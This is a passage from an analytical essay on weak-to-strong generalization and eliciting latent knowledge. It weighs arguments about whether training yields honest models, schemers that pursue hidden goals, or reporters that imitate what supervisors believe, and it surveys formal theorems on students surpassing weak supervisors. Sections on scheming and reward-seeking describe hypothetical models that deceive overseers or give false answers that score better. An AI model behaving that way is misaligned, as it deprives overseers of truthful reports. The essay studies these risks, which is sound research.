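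They do not think an explicit internal objective would change this much. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it searched through enough plans, it would probably find ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room without operating, but they see no reason for it to blackmail the hospital's administrators. Carlsmith replies that people seem to have explicit goals that explain what they do. Someone may buy a plane ticket because they want to go to New York and understand how the ticket will get them there. If AI systems plan in a similar way, he thinks it is reasonable to attribute goals to them in more than a loose sense.

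If models have no separate goal slot, Hubinger's comparison of goals by their length and Carlsmith's figure of 50 bits are both much less convincing. That leaves a less precise claim, that a little training can change which of a model's existing concepts its answers depend on. Weak-to-strong experiments are relevant to this claim whether or not models have anything like a goal slot.

### Cheapness does not favour the intended concept

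If Carlsmith is right that a model can adopt any concept in its world model as a goal using about 50 parameters or fewer, then honesty would take very few parameters, but so would telling people what they want to hear. Similarly, a model that judges answers could use very few parameters to learn to recognize either correct answers or answers that most people would believe. Carlsmith's argument therefore removes most of one reason to expect scheming goals, at least if what matters is the share of the model's capacity they save. But it gives no reason to expect the intended goal over some other concept the model understands.

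Hubinger's concern about the duckling also remains. The pointer to its mother may be no longer than the pointer to the first thing it saw, but training still has to find the right one. Only examples where the mother and the first thing seen differ can help, and a weak supervisor mislabels some of those, so we have to weigh the length of each pointer against the evidence in the labels.

Weak-to-strong experiments show what happens in such cases. To find out whether a student had moved closer to the intended concept or to its supervisor's answers, Burns and colleagues compared its accuracy with how often it agreed with the supervisor on test questions. Suppose that on a set of yes-or-no questions the supervisor is right R times and wrong E times. The student corrects c of the supervisor's errors and gets s of the supervisor's right answers wrong. Then:

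student's correct answers = R − s + c

agreements with the supervisor = R − s + (E − c)

A student trained on a supervisor's labels is right more often than it agrees with the supervisor exactly when it corrects more than half of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found students that did this in a handful of settings where the confidence loss worked best.

These cases are direct evidence that training can select the intended concept even when another rule fits the labels better. They go beyond Carlsmith's argument, which gives no reason for the intended concept to win, and beyond ordinary examples of good generalization, where the labels are right. However, they all depend on the confidence loss, which rewards students for keeping their own predictions when the labels differ. With naive fine-tuning, students consistently agreed with their supervisors, often more frequently than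 the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors.

The competing rule may also have been unusually hard to learn. A model probably learns much more from human text about which answers are correct than about which mistakes a particular small language model will make. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a human supervisor could be much easier to imitate. When they made imitation trivial by adding the weak label to each question, students recovered almost none of the gap on average. The favourable cases therefore show that a model can adopt the intended concept over an unfamiliar rule, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so when it knows both equally well.

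### Salience during training

A concept may be easier to select if training often involves it. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites earlier work for the hypothesis that weak labels make concepts from pretraining more salient, which would let the student use knowledge it already had. Burns and colleagues leave open how best to define salience, and experiments on it have to rely on indirect measures.

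Carlsmith reaches the idea by asking which goals a schemer would have. If training produced the simplest possible long-term goal, a model that had spent all of training collecting gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen in the universe. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. In most accounts of scheming, the model's goal is connected to its training, as a lasting desire for gold would be. One possible explanation is that concepts that matter in training become simpler to represent or easier to turn into goals. But this would also apply to the intended goal, which matters a great deal in training. Training a model on honest answers, for example, would make honesty more salient to it than hydrogen.

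Carlsmith notes that the same reasoning favours reward as a goal. The score a model receives for its current task is at least as relevant to training as what the trainers meant the score to measure. A model whose only goal was this score would not be a schemer in Carlsmith's sense, because gaining power later would not be its reason for behaving well. It would still give a false answer whenever it predicted that the false answer would score better.

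Hubinger thinks it unlikely that a model would literally care about reward. "Reward" could mean the value of a mathematical function or the state of certain transistors, and he expects either to be complicated to specify in terms of the model's surroundings. Trainers could also include examples in which the recorded number changes but their instructions do not, so a model that cared about the number would do badly. He expects the simplest target to be something the model already has a concept of, probably something about people. The concept could be what people want, but it could also be what they will approve of.

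In a weak-to-strong experiment, agreement with the supervisor takes the place of reward. So salience is a fairly good reason to discount a goal like maximizing hydrogen, but a poor reason to discount the goal of imitating the supervisor.

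## The view that training selects a model of the supervisor

A model that understands people well could learn to answer questions by reporting what it has worked out about the world, or by working out what its supervisor would believe and reporting that. Christiano and colleagues argue that training might produce a model that does the second even if every label is right, and that wrong labels make this more likely.

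The argument in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is about what could happen. The report tests each training method it proposes by looking for a plausible situation in which the method would fail, and rejects the method if it finds one, however unlikely. The aim is a method that will still work for systems much more capable than people. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that such a method exists.

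### How the two reporters work

The example is again the AI system that guards a diamond, with a reporter that answers questions about what the system knows. Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the system and its trainers reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a set of variables with links between those that depend on each other, so that the values of some can be used to calculate probabilities for the rest. The system's net might have a variable for what is at each point in the room. A person's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

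To predict what the camera will show, the system first computes what is likely to happen in the room. The direct translator converts the results into the person's variables. To find the diamond, it searches the room for a point that contains a diamond and checks which of the person's descriptions fits that place. The human simulator does not use these results, and instead reasons as a person would from only the video and the planned actions.

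Harder questions can rule out some reporters that imitate people, but not all of them. Someone who deliberately tampers with the camera knows what happened, so they can correctly label a video that would fool anyone else. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would get this label wrong. Training could instead produce a reporter that uses human concepts as well as possible and checks for every trick a person could have thought of. It would match the new label but still miss tampering that depended on physics no person understands. AI assistants could help people understand and label more of these cases, but Christiano and colleagues reply that the system may learn things in training that people and their assistants could not discover with similar resources.

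### Why simplicity may not favour the direct translator

If the labels cannot separate the two reporters, a penalty on some other property, such as complexity, might. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only needs a mapping from each human concept to something in the system. The direct translator therefore seems simpler, especially if it only has to answer questions about diamonds.

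Christiano and colleagues answer that the size of the human simulator depends only on how complicated human reasoning is. The size of the direct translator also depends on the system, and could keep growing as the system becomes more sophisticated. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. Suppose the system keeps track of every cell, but people see only the number of live cells in large blocks. People might think in terms of moving objects, each of which is a pattern of cells. The direct translator has to store these patterns, so it grows in proportion to the number of cells in them. The human simulator only has to store how the objects seem to behave, which takes less additional information as the patterns grow. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler.

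The AI could also be so unlike a person that translation itself leads to human simulation. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* raises the worry that the simplest translation might be for the AI to generate the observations its own model predicts, such as a video, and then work out what a person would conclude from them.

How serious this is for language models depends on how closely their concepts resemble human ones. Christiano and colleagues accept that language models may think mostly in human concepts, but also think some of the models' thinking may be quite alien. Carlsmith's argument that selecting the intended concept takes little information depends on the model already having the concept in a usable form. If it does, the Game of Life example is a weak objection. If the model has only a vast number of lower-level facts from which one could calculate the answer,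 selecting the intended concept could take much more than 50 bits.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes usually recovered the right answer from the models' middle layers even when their outputs were wrong. Learning to give Bob's answers had therefore not erased the models' knowledge, and the success of simple probes suggests that such knowledge is often easy to extract. But the experiment tested whether the knowledge was accessible, not whether training on faulty labels would make a model use it.

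### Penalties on computation and inconsistency

Researchers could also penalize a reporter for how much computation it uses. The human simulator has to reason through a person's whole view of the situation to answer even one question, while the direct translator can reuse work the system has already done. The direct translator's advantage could grow as the system becomes more capable, because the system does more of the work. But if the system's net has 10¹³ variables, even looking up the relevant ones could take longer than simulating a person.

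Christiano and colleagues consider this approach more promising than penalizing complexity. For it to work, the training questions would have to be hard enough that simulating a person took a lot of computation, and the direct translator would have to be the best way to save time. They could not rule out that someone could construct such a dataset.

A related penalty would discourage reporters from using the system's final results, such as the predicted video. The direct translator can report a theft as soon as the system predicts it, while the human simulator has to wait for the video. But sometimes people's beliefs are easier to predict than the facts. Suppose a robber disables the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. The system can already predict that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter could save time by calling the diamond safe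 as soon as the system predicts either that it will be safe or that people will think so.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest comparing a reporter's answers across many situations, because the human simulator's answers might show odd patterns. In their example, the system predicts that a harmless-looking action gives a 49 per cent chance that the camera is tampered with and a 1 per cent chance that the diamond is really protected. People think both are unlikely and do not know that the action matters. When the diamond looks safe, they consider the two explanations about equally likely and see little reason to believe both. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25 per cent of cases and protection in another 25 per cent, but hardly ever both together. The direct translator treats the two events as independent. People could notice the human simulator's suspicious pattern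 and penalize it.

A more sophisticated simulator could adjust its answers to avoid this pattern. But finding the pattern and knowing which way to correct it would take extra work, so answering honestly might take less work overall. Christiano and colleagues give reasons why cheating could still take little work, but say their argument is far from watertight.

Later proposals have met similar objections. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. The human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the video.

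None of this shows that training usually selects the human simulator. The counterexamples often require a system far larger or stranger than the human model it has to translate into. Christiano and colleagues came to doubt that there was one fundamental obstacle, since several of their penalties handled the simplest cases. Their argument is strongest against the assumption that honest answers must be simpler because they involve no imitation.

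### What even rare mistakes do

Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels so that they can study which reporter training tends to produce when both fit the labels equally well. If training tended to produce the direct translator, it could also do so despite a few wrong labels. They call the amount of error it could tolerate a margin of error. For example, if 10,000 labels were enough to train the direct translator, the method could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. Weak-to-strong experiments often use supervisors that are wrong on at least 20 per cent of questions.

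One proposal is to penalize a reporter only when a person compares its answer with an alternative and finds the alternative unambiguously better. An honest reporter would then lose nothing when the person was merely unsure. An AI critic could also point out ways the person might be mistaken, so that they withheld judgement more often. If a few labels determined which of the two reporters training selected, researchers might be able to find them by their unusual influence on training, and then check or discard them.

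*A problem and three ideas* similarly proposes judging pairs of answers only when the comparison is very easy. These proposals all depend on the supervisor knowing when a judgment might be wrong. They would not help with a mistake that the supervisor makes confidently and a critic fails to explain.

### Why future models may know their supervisors better

Training is less likely to produce imitation of the supervisor if the model has to build its own simulation of the supervisor, because building one takes a lot of computation. A model trained on human text has already done much of this work. A summary published with *A problem and three ideas* says that, for a system that already predicts people, saying what they would say might be simpler than learning a second translation from its knowledge into human language. The post also describes the honest model and the imitating model as sharing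 almost all their computation, so which one training selects could depend on a small part of the network.

Christiano and colleagues think this sharing is almost inevitable if the reporter and the rest of the system train together. They still concentrate on reporters that build their own model of people. They consider this case harder to solve because preventing a reporter from reusing the system's knowledge of people would not stop it from building such a model. But the shared case may matter more for predicting what present methods will produce, because imitation takes much less computation when the reporter can reuse that knowledge.

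Burns and colleagues call this problem *imitation saliency* and list it as a limitation of their own experiments. Pretraining gives models practice in predicting people, but the students in these experiments had no comparable practice in predicting small language models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues think this may make today's results look better than results with human supervisors would. They also suggest that techniques to stop a student from fitting its labels too closely, which did little in their experiments, might matter more for a student that can fit them well.

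A future model may still find some human mistakes hard to predict. It could know what people generally believe without knowing which bug a tired reviewer will overlook in a particular program. But many mistakes follow familiar patterns, such as trusting a confident tone or repeating a popular misconception, and human writing contains a lot of evidence about these patterns. A model could reproduce such mistakes without knowing anything about the individual reviewer.

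### The comparison in bits

The disagreement between this view and Carlsmith's can be quantified. He estimates that one concept is at most about 50 bits harder to point at than another. The arithmetic below is a rough illustration of how many labels it takes for better predictions of the supervisor to make up for a disadvantage of that size. It does not come from any of the works named here.

Suppose training selects the rule that gives the shortest total description of the labels. The total includes the bits needed to specify the rule and the bits needed to record the labels once one knows what the rule predicts. If a rule is wrong about a fraction e of the labels, and its errors are independent, recording each yes-or-no label takes on average

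H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits

A supervisor that is 80 per cent accurate mislabels 20 per cent of questions. A student that follows the intended concept can therefore give each of its answers an 80 per cent chance of matching the supervisor's label. A label that matches takes 0.32 bits to encode and one that does not takes 2.32 bits, so the average is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. This average is also the cross-entropy loss in naive fine-tuning. A student that predicted the supervisor's labels perfectly would have a loss of zero.

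Suppose it takes 50 more bits to pick out the supervisor's judgement than to pick out the intended concept. Perfect imitation saves 0.72 bits per label, so it makes up the difference after about 70 labels (50 / 0.72). If half of the supervisor's errors were unpredictable, the best imitation might match only 90 per cent of labels. It would then leave 0.47 bits per label unexplained and save 0.25, so it would need about 200 labels.

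| Supervisor accuracy (%) | Labels the imitator predicts (%) | Bits saved per label | Labels needed to make up 50 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 0.25 | 200 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.72 | 70 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.081 | 620 |
| 99.99 | 100 | 0.0015 | 34,000 |

Reducing the supervisor's error rate twentyfold, from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, keeps the intended concept ahead of perfect imitation for only about nine times as long. Even with one mistake in 10,000 labels, perfect imitation would catch up after about 34,000 labels.

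The student could also combine the two rules by adopting the intended concept and learning some exceptions to it. Suppose the supervisor is always wrong about a recognizable kind of question that makes up 1 per cent of the data. Learning this exception saves about 0.024 bits per label, so if the exception takes 50 bits to specify, learning it becomes worthwhile after about 2,100 labels. A student could therefore be mostly honest and still reproduce the supervisor's most regular mistakes.

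### The prior and the labels

EleutherAI describes weak-to-strong generalization in similar terms. Bayesian reasoning starts with a *prior*, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the data, and adjusts it according to how well each hypothesis predicts the data. EleutherAI suggests that the weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's imperfect rules than for the truth, but that the student's prior favours the truth. When a student outperforms its supervisor, the prior has outweighed the labels.

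In the example with perfect imitation, each label multiplies the odds in favour of imitation by about 1.65 on average, so 70 labels are enough to reverse a 50-bit advantage for the intended concept, or odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. To keep its lead after 10,000 such labels, the intended concept would need an advantage of about 7,200 bits, or 2,500 if the best imitation matched only 90 per cent of them.

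Students beat their supervisors after training on thousands of labels, so the 50-bit version of this calculation cannot describe those experiments. One likely reason is that the students had no ready-made model of the supervisor. EleutherAI's supervisor has half a billion parameters, which take 8 billion bits to store at 16 bits each. If a student had to specify all of them, training would favor perfect imitation only after about 11 billion labels. The student could probably predict many of the supervisor's errors with far less information, so the real figure must be lower. But it could easily be high enough that training would still favor the intended concept in a typical experiment.

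This makes the favourable results harder to extend to human supervisors. If the student learned the intended concept because imitation would have required building a model of its supervisor, that concept could lose its advantage when the student already has such a model. EleutherAI's reading is compatible with this, because it leaves open how large the prior is and whether it would favour the truth over human judgement.

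Developers cannot tell from the weak labels whether a model has learned the intended concept or learned to predict its supervisor, and EleutherAI concludes that they would need a source of truth more reliable than ordinary human supervision to verify that the model has generalized well.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The figures assume that a student following the intended concept must account for each supervisor error separately. Real errors are often related. If the supervisor misunderstands one question, it will probably misunderstand ten rewordings of it. Those ten labels are much weaker evidence for a complete model of the supervisor than ten unrelated mistakes, because the student might explain them with a single exception. Imitation would then need more labels to catch up with the intended concept. The figures also assume yes-or-no labels, whereas Burns and colleagues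 used probabilities on the language tasks.

A more serious doubt is whether training selects rules by description length at all. Gradient descent adjusts the pretrained parameters in small steps, without comparing every available rule to find the shortest account of the data. It may therefore learn a longer rule that requires little change to what the model already does, instead of a slightly shorter rule that is hard to reach from the pretrained parameters.

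If so, neither 50 bits nor 70 labels is much use for predicting the outcome. It depends on which rule improves the student's predictions soonest and whether training stops before the other rule takes over. When the gap between the models was wide, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy on reward modelling rise and then fall within a single pass over the data. That would make sense if the students learned something close to the intended concept first and the supervisor's errors later. This pattern gives developers some reason to hope that short training will help, but the order could be different for a model that already predicts its supervisor well.

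Hubinger's claim that training favours schemers because their goals are simpler relies on much the same assumption about description length, that being a few bits simpler makes a goal much more likely. Anyone who accepts this should also accept that a few hundred faulty labels can outweigh those bits. Rejecting it leaves less reason to fear simple scheming goals, but then the few bits needed to point to the intended concept are no longer evidence that training will find it.

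## The view that the student only averages out errors

A student can outperform its supervisor without knowing the intended concept or having a model of the supervisor, as long as it copies the supervisor's errors less faithfully than its correct answers. The errors may not fit any rule the student can learn, or training may stop before the student has learned them. Researchers saw students outperform their teachers long before anyone trained large language models on weak labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) traces the observation to at least 2006. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) cites a case in which the student was no more powerful than the teacher, so greater prior knowledge is an unlikely explanation there.

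### A student that cannot copy every error

Charikar and colleagues prove one of the simplest results of this kind. They divide each model into two parts. One part turns an input into a *representation*, a list of numbers that depends on pretraining and stays fixed during fine-tuning. The other part computes a score from that list, for example as a weighted sum, and fine-tuning adjusts only this part. Let f be the true score for an input, w the supervisor's score and s the student's, and let E stand for the average over all inputs. The theorem is

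E[(s − f)²] ≤ E[(w − f)²] − E[(s − w)²]

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the student's disagreement with the supervisor, which Charikar and colleagues call the *misfit*.

The theorem has three conditions. The student must fit the supervisor's scores as closely as any function available to it could, over all inputs and not just a sample. The set of available functions must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Weighted sums of fixed features meet this condition. Finally, some setting of the student's adjustable part must give every input its correct score. The supervisor's errors can follow any pattern.

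The proof treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to their average squared difference. The student ends up at s, the available point closest to w. Because the set is convex and contains f, the student could also move a small fraction u of the way from s towards f. Its squared distance from w would then be

E[(w − s)²] − 2u · E[(w − s)(f − s)] + u² · E[(f − s)²]

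For very small u, the last term is negligible. If the average in the middle term were positive, the move would bring the student closer to w, which is impossible because s is already the closest point. That average must therefore be zero or negative. The supervisor's error can be written as

E[(w − f)²] = E[(w − s)²] + E[(s − f)²] − 2 · E[(w − s)(f − s)]

Subtracting zero or a negative number cannot make the total smaller, so the supervisor's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error. Geometrically, the lines from s to w and from s to f meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the result is a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

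Suppose questions come in pairs of rewordings, and the student must give both wordings the same score. The true score for one pair is 6. The supervisor gives one wording 10 and the other 4, so its squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. The student's best fit to these scores is 7 for both wordings. Its squared error is then 1, and its misfit to the supervisor's scores is 9, which equals the supervisor's error minus the student's. The student improves on the supervisor because it must score both wordings the same, and it can do so without any concept of what the scores measure.

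If the supervisor had given both wordings a 9, the student would have done the same. The misfit would be zero, and the student would keep the whole error. A student that could score each wording separately would copy the original 10 and 4 and also gain nothing. The guaranteed gain is zero whenever the student can reproduce the supervisor's scores exactly.

The gain can also exceed the misfit. If the student could not give scores above 8 and the supervisor gave both wordings 10, the student would give both 8. Its misfit would be 4, but its error would fall by 12, from 16 to 4. When the available functions are all the weighted sums of some fixed features, there is no such limit and the gain equals the misfit. This is the special case of Li and Cai's formula in which the student could learn the truth perfectly from correct labels.

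Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version of the bound for students that can only approximate the true function and that train on a finite number of labels. If the best function available to the student has squared error ε, the bound weakens by a term of order √ε. It also weakens by a second term that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving that term takes sixteen times as many labels.

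In experiments with artificial data, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. Charikar and colleagues then tried predicting properties of molecules, with a pretrained model as the student and much smaller models as supervisors. On one dataset, the student's true error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit for all eight supervisors, by about 0.04 to 0.17, so the extra terms mattered in practice. The supervisor's error minus the misfit was still useful for choosing among the students, since the student with the smallest value also had the smallest true error.

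A student's disagreement with its supervisor improves accuracy only when the student can represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the one with the better representation supervised the other, the student lost roughly as much accuracy as the misfit between them. The same happened when they kept the original roles but gave both models very little data for learning their representations, because the smaller model, still the supervisor, then learned the better representation.

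Prior knowledge could help a student meet that condition. Charikar and colleagues compare the student to someone who speaks several languages and finds Italian easier to learn than a monolingual person would. If a weighted sum of the features in a student's representation gives the right answer to every question, the representation comes close to containing the intended concept. But in the example of the reworded questions, the truth is available to the student only because rewordings have the same true score. The theorem applies to both kinds of student. It does not cover classification or non-convex sets, so it does not directly cover the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, who fine-tuned whole models on yes-or-no questions.

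### Errors surrounded by correct labels

Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for classification. They assume that each input has *neighbours*, such as paraphrases, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. If the supervisor mislabels a review but correctly labels many of its paraphrases, a student that copies the mistake will usually get those paraphrases wrong too.

The formal condition, called *expansion*, relates the correctly and incorrectly labelled inputs that have the same true answer. It covers groups of correctly labelled inputs that some available student would answer correctly and consistently. If such a group is large enough, its neighbours must include a large enough share of the mislabelled inputs. For example, if the expansion c is 0.9 and the group contains 80 per cent of the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must include more than 72 per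 cent of the mislabelled ones. A student that answers the group correctly and gives every neighbour the same answer will then correct at least that share of the mistakes.

Let α be the supervisor's error rate on inputs with a given true answer, D the share on which student and supervisor disagree, and ρ the share on which the student treats some neighbours differently. If the student also fits the weak labels reasonably well, then

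student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c) + [2α / (1 − 2α)] · ρ

Without any assumption about neighbours, we can conclude only that the student's error is at most D + α. Expansion lowers this limit, and inconsistency between neighbours raises it.

Lang and colleagues tested the condition on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counted words could copy this rule exactly by weighting those two words and ignoring the rest. Their student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of sentences. The results below are for reviews the supervisor had labelled, and the student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

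| True answer | Expansion | Supervisor's error (%) | Student's disagreement (%) | Upper limit on student's error (%) | Student's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The limits come from a slightly tighter version of the formula. The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but did slightly worse than the supervisor on positive reviews, where expansion was much lower. The student also did fairly well on reviews the supervisor had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16 per cent on negative reviews and 29 per cent on positive ones.

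This is only one task, and Lang and colleagues had to estimate expansion with a heuristic. The heuristic samples some of the possible groups and takes the worst of those, so it may miss worse ones. They also needed the correct labels to separate the supervisor's mistakes from its correct answers.

The student was averaging over neighbouring reviews, but what it had already learned about meaning largely determined which reviews it treated as similar. It needed a representation that places reviews with similar meanings close together, which SentenceBERT had acquired in earlier training. It did not need to have separated positive from negative reviews before training on the labels.

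### A student that could copy everything

A student can outperform its supervisor even if it can imitate the supervisor perfectly. Wu and Sahai (2025) prove this in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* for a student that fits every weak label. The supervisor's accuracy approaches that of random guessing, but under some conditions the student's accuracy on new questions approaches 100 per cent.

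The inputs have a very large number of normally distributed features, and the sign of one feature determines the correct answer. In both models' representations, a small group of features that includes this one varies more than the others, but the group stands out more in the student's. The supervisor learns from n correct labels and then labels a much larger set of inputs for the student. Both models use the smallest weights that fit all their labels.

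A feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to affect the output, so this way of training favours prominent features. The supervisor's labels contain a slight signal from the correct feature, which adds up over many examples. The student still fits the wrong labels, but mostly by spreading small weights over a huge number of other features, whose effects largely cancel on new inputs. As the number of weak labels grows, the student goes from random guessing to almost perfect accuracy.

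This seems to conflict with Burns and colleagues' point that unlimited data should lead to perfect imitation. But Wu and Sahai's student always has more features than labels, so the labels never fully determine its weights.

Wu and Sahai assume that the student's representation already emphasizes the right feature, which they interpret as an idealized effect of pretraining. This is close to assuming that the intended concept is salient. But the student still needs the weak labels. In some versions of their model, it guesses at random when it trains only on the n correct labels used to train the supervisor.

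Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, study two-layer networks without pretraining. The first layer keeps its random initial parameters, and training adjusts only the second. The student differs from the supervisor only in having many more units. It can still become more accurate than the supervisor if training stops early, but if training continues until it fits the supervisor's answers completely, it copies the supervisor's errors too.

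Early stopping works because gradient descent learns some patterns much faster than others. In a network of this kind, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern by time t, where λ depends on the pattern. Suppose the truth is a single pattern of size 1. The supervisor is too small to represent it perfectly and produces 0.8 times the truth plus an unrelated error with a mean square of 0.16. Its squared error is then 0.2² + 0.16 = 0.2. If λ is 10 for the true pattern and 0.1 for the unrelated error, then by t = 0.5 the student has learned over 99 per cent of the supervisor's version of the truth but about 5 per cent of the error. The student's squared error is about 0.043, roughly a fifth of the supervisor's. With unlimited training, it would rise to the supervisor's 0.2.

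Most of the student's remaining error arises because the supervisor understates the true pattern. A student that starts from zero can learn less of any pattern in the supervisor's answers, but it cannot increase 0.8 to 1. Medvedev and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the supervisor's error. A supervisor with an error of 0.2 therefore cannot produce a student with an error below 0.03. The limit does not apply to a student that starts from a pretrained predictor.

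In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find that the student can come close to this limit. For one common type of network and a target made of patterns of a single frequency, the student's error scales with the square of the supervisor's. The derivation assumes that the random features behave like normally distributed ones. With other stopping times or targets, the improvement can be smaller or absent. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* reaches a related conclusion for networks trained with a penalty on large weights, where the gain can change how quickly test error falls with scale.

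These results show that a student can recover part of the gap without pretraining, but they depend on the student being well suited to the task. In the example, the student improves because it learns the true pattern a hundred times faster than the error. If the two rates were reversed, it would learn the error first. Pretraining could be the reason a language model learns the intended concept faster than the error, in which case early stopping and prior knowledge would be parts of the same explanation.

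Real fine-tuning can also change a model's representation, which random-feature networks cannot do. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), Oh and colleagues analyse a linear supervisor network and a two-layer nonlinear student that learns its own features. The data contain useful signals of varying difficulty mixed with noise. Like Medvedev and colleagues, they give the student no pretraining. The student first corrects some of its supervisor's labels, but too much training can then make it less accurate. One could therefore expect the rise and later fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues often saw on reward modelling even if their students had not known the intended concept in advance.

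### Theories that give the student prior knowledge

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study regularization and pretrained knowledge as separate sources of improvement. They begin with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features while penalizing large weights. The supervisor and student use the same features, so the student has no advantage in what it can represent. The best penalty for the supervisor is

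λ* = σ² · (number of features / number of training examples)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the supervisor's own training labels. With a variance of 1 and twice as many examples as features, λ* is 0.5. If the supervisor's penalty is at least this high, the student can never beat it. If the penalty is lower, the supervisor has fitted some of the noise, and a student with a suitable penalty of its own can undo part of the damage. When the student has more features than examples, it needs a penalty within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works.

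A student of this kind only does what a better-tuned supervisor would have done itself. The proof assumes that no direction in the data is more likely to matter than any other. Moniri and Hassani next let the student penalize some directions less than others. If these penalties suit the task, the student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty. They suggest this advantage could come from a better architecture or more effective pretraining, so a gain described as "regularization" may still depend on prior knowledge.

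Their third model depends directly on that knowledge. The correct answer combines an easy component, specific to the task, with a hard one that many tasks share. The supervisor can learn only the easy component. The student already knows the hard component from pretraining and learns the easy one from the supervisor's labels. This illustrates how weak labels could lead a student to use existing knowledge on a new task. But the proof covers only one step of gradient descent, and it assumes that the student has the hard component from the start.

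*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* follows training over many steps and gives the student less to begin with. Awano and Suzuki represent a reward as a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction in a d-dimensional space. The student has learned which smaller, s-dimensional subspace contains the direction for the task in question, but has not learned the direction itself. The supervisor has already learned that direction almost exactly.

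Awano and Suzuki prove that the student can then find the direction in a number of steps that, up to logarithmic factors, grows as s^(3/2) and does not depend on d. One can think of s as a measure of how much the student still has to learn. The student would have to search the whole space if s were d, but if s were 1, pretraining would already have identified the direction and the labels would only have to indicate it.

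In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, many of the student's neurons came to point almost exactly in the right direction within 10,000 steps. When Awano and Suzuki trained the same student with standard fine-tuning on correct answers, it had not finished learning after 20 million steps. But the standard method drew inputs from all 1,024 dimensions, whereas the weakly supervised student was mostly trained on the supervisor's answers to inputs in the subspace it had already learned. The weakly supervised method also transformed those answers to make the direction easier to find. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the value of focusing the search on a known subspace than for any advantage of weak labels over correct ones.

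The theorem also does not establish that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the task. It guarantees only that the student will come about as close to the right direction as the supervisor has. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses its supervisor because it learns the task while keeping abilities from pretraining that the supervisor never had. That would be valuable in practice, but it does not explain a positive PGR on the supervised task. The proof does not cover training of the network's second layer either, so it applies to the features the student learns but not yet to its final answers.

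### What would distinguish the explanations

None of these theorems can show which explanation is right for language models, because each assumes much of what is in dispute. Medvedev and colleagues show that prior knowledge is unnecessary in networks that learn the true pattern faster than the errors. Awano and Suzuki show that prior knowledge can make learning fast, but they assume the student has that knowledge. Empirical evidence is needed to determine whether a pretrained language model resembles either student.

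How much a student disagrees with its supervisor is poor evidence of whether it is averaging out errors or selecting a concept it already knows. Charikar and colleagues note that Burns and colleagues also found larger gains when student and supervisor disagreed more, and they present their theorem as a precise account of this pattern. But a student can improve on its supervisor only where the two disagree, so some relation between disagreement and improvement would appear in either case.

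Varying the supervisor's training would be more informative. If the student only compensates for a supervisor that fitted noise, as in Moniri and Hassani's first model, tuning the supervisor better should remove most of the gain. If the student has relevant knowledge that the supervisor lacks, much of the gain should remain. A student with the same size and pretraining as the supervisor would also be a useful comparison, since it has no additional knowledge to draw on. Any improvement it makes would roughly indicate how much averaging alone can do.

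The most direct test is to vary what the student learned in pretraining while keeping its size and the weak labels the same. If the student only averages out errors, it should still improve without the concept when its architecture suits the task. Most of the gain should disappear, however, if improvement depends on selecting a concept the student already holds. Such a test needs careful interpretation, because pretraining also changes which inputs a model treats as similar.

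Averaging should remove mistakes that look arbitrary to the student, but not those that affect a whole group of similar questions. For instance, if a supervisor wrongly accepts every argument that cites a famous scientist, averaging over nearby examples will not help because they are mislabelled in the same way. A student that already has the intended concept might still correct some of these mistakes.

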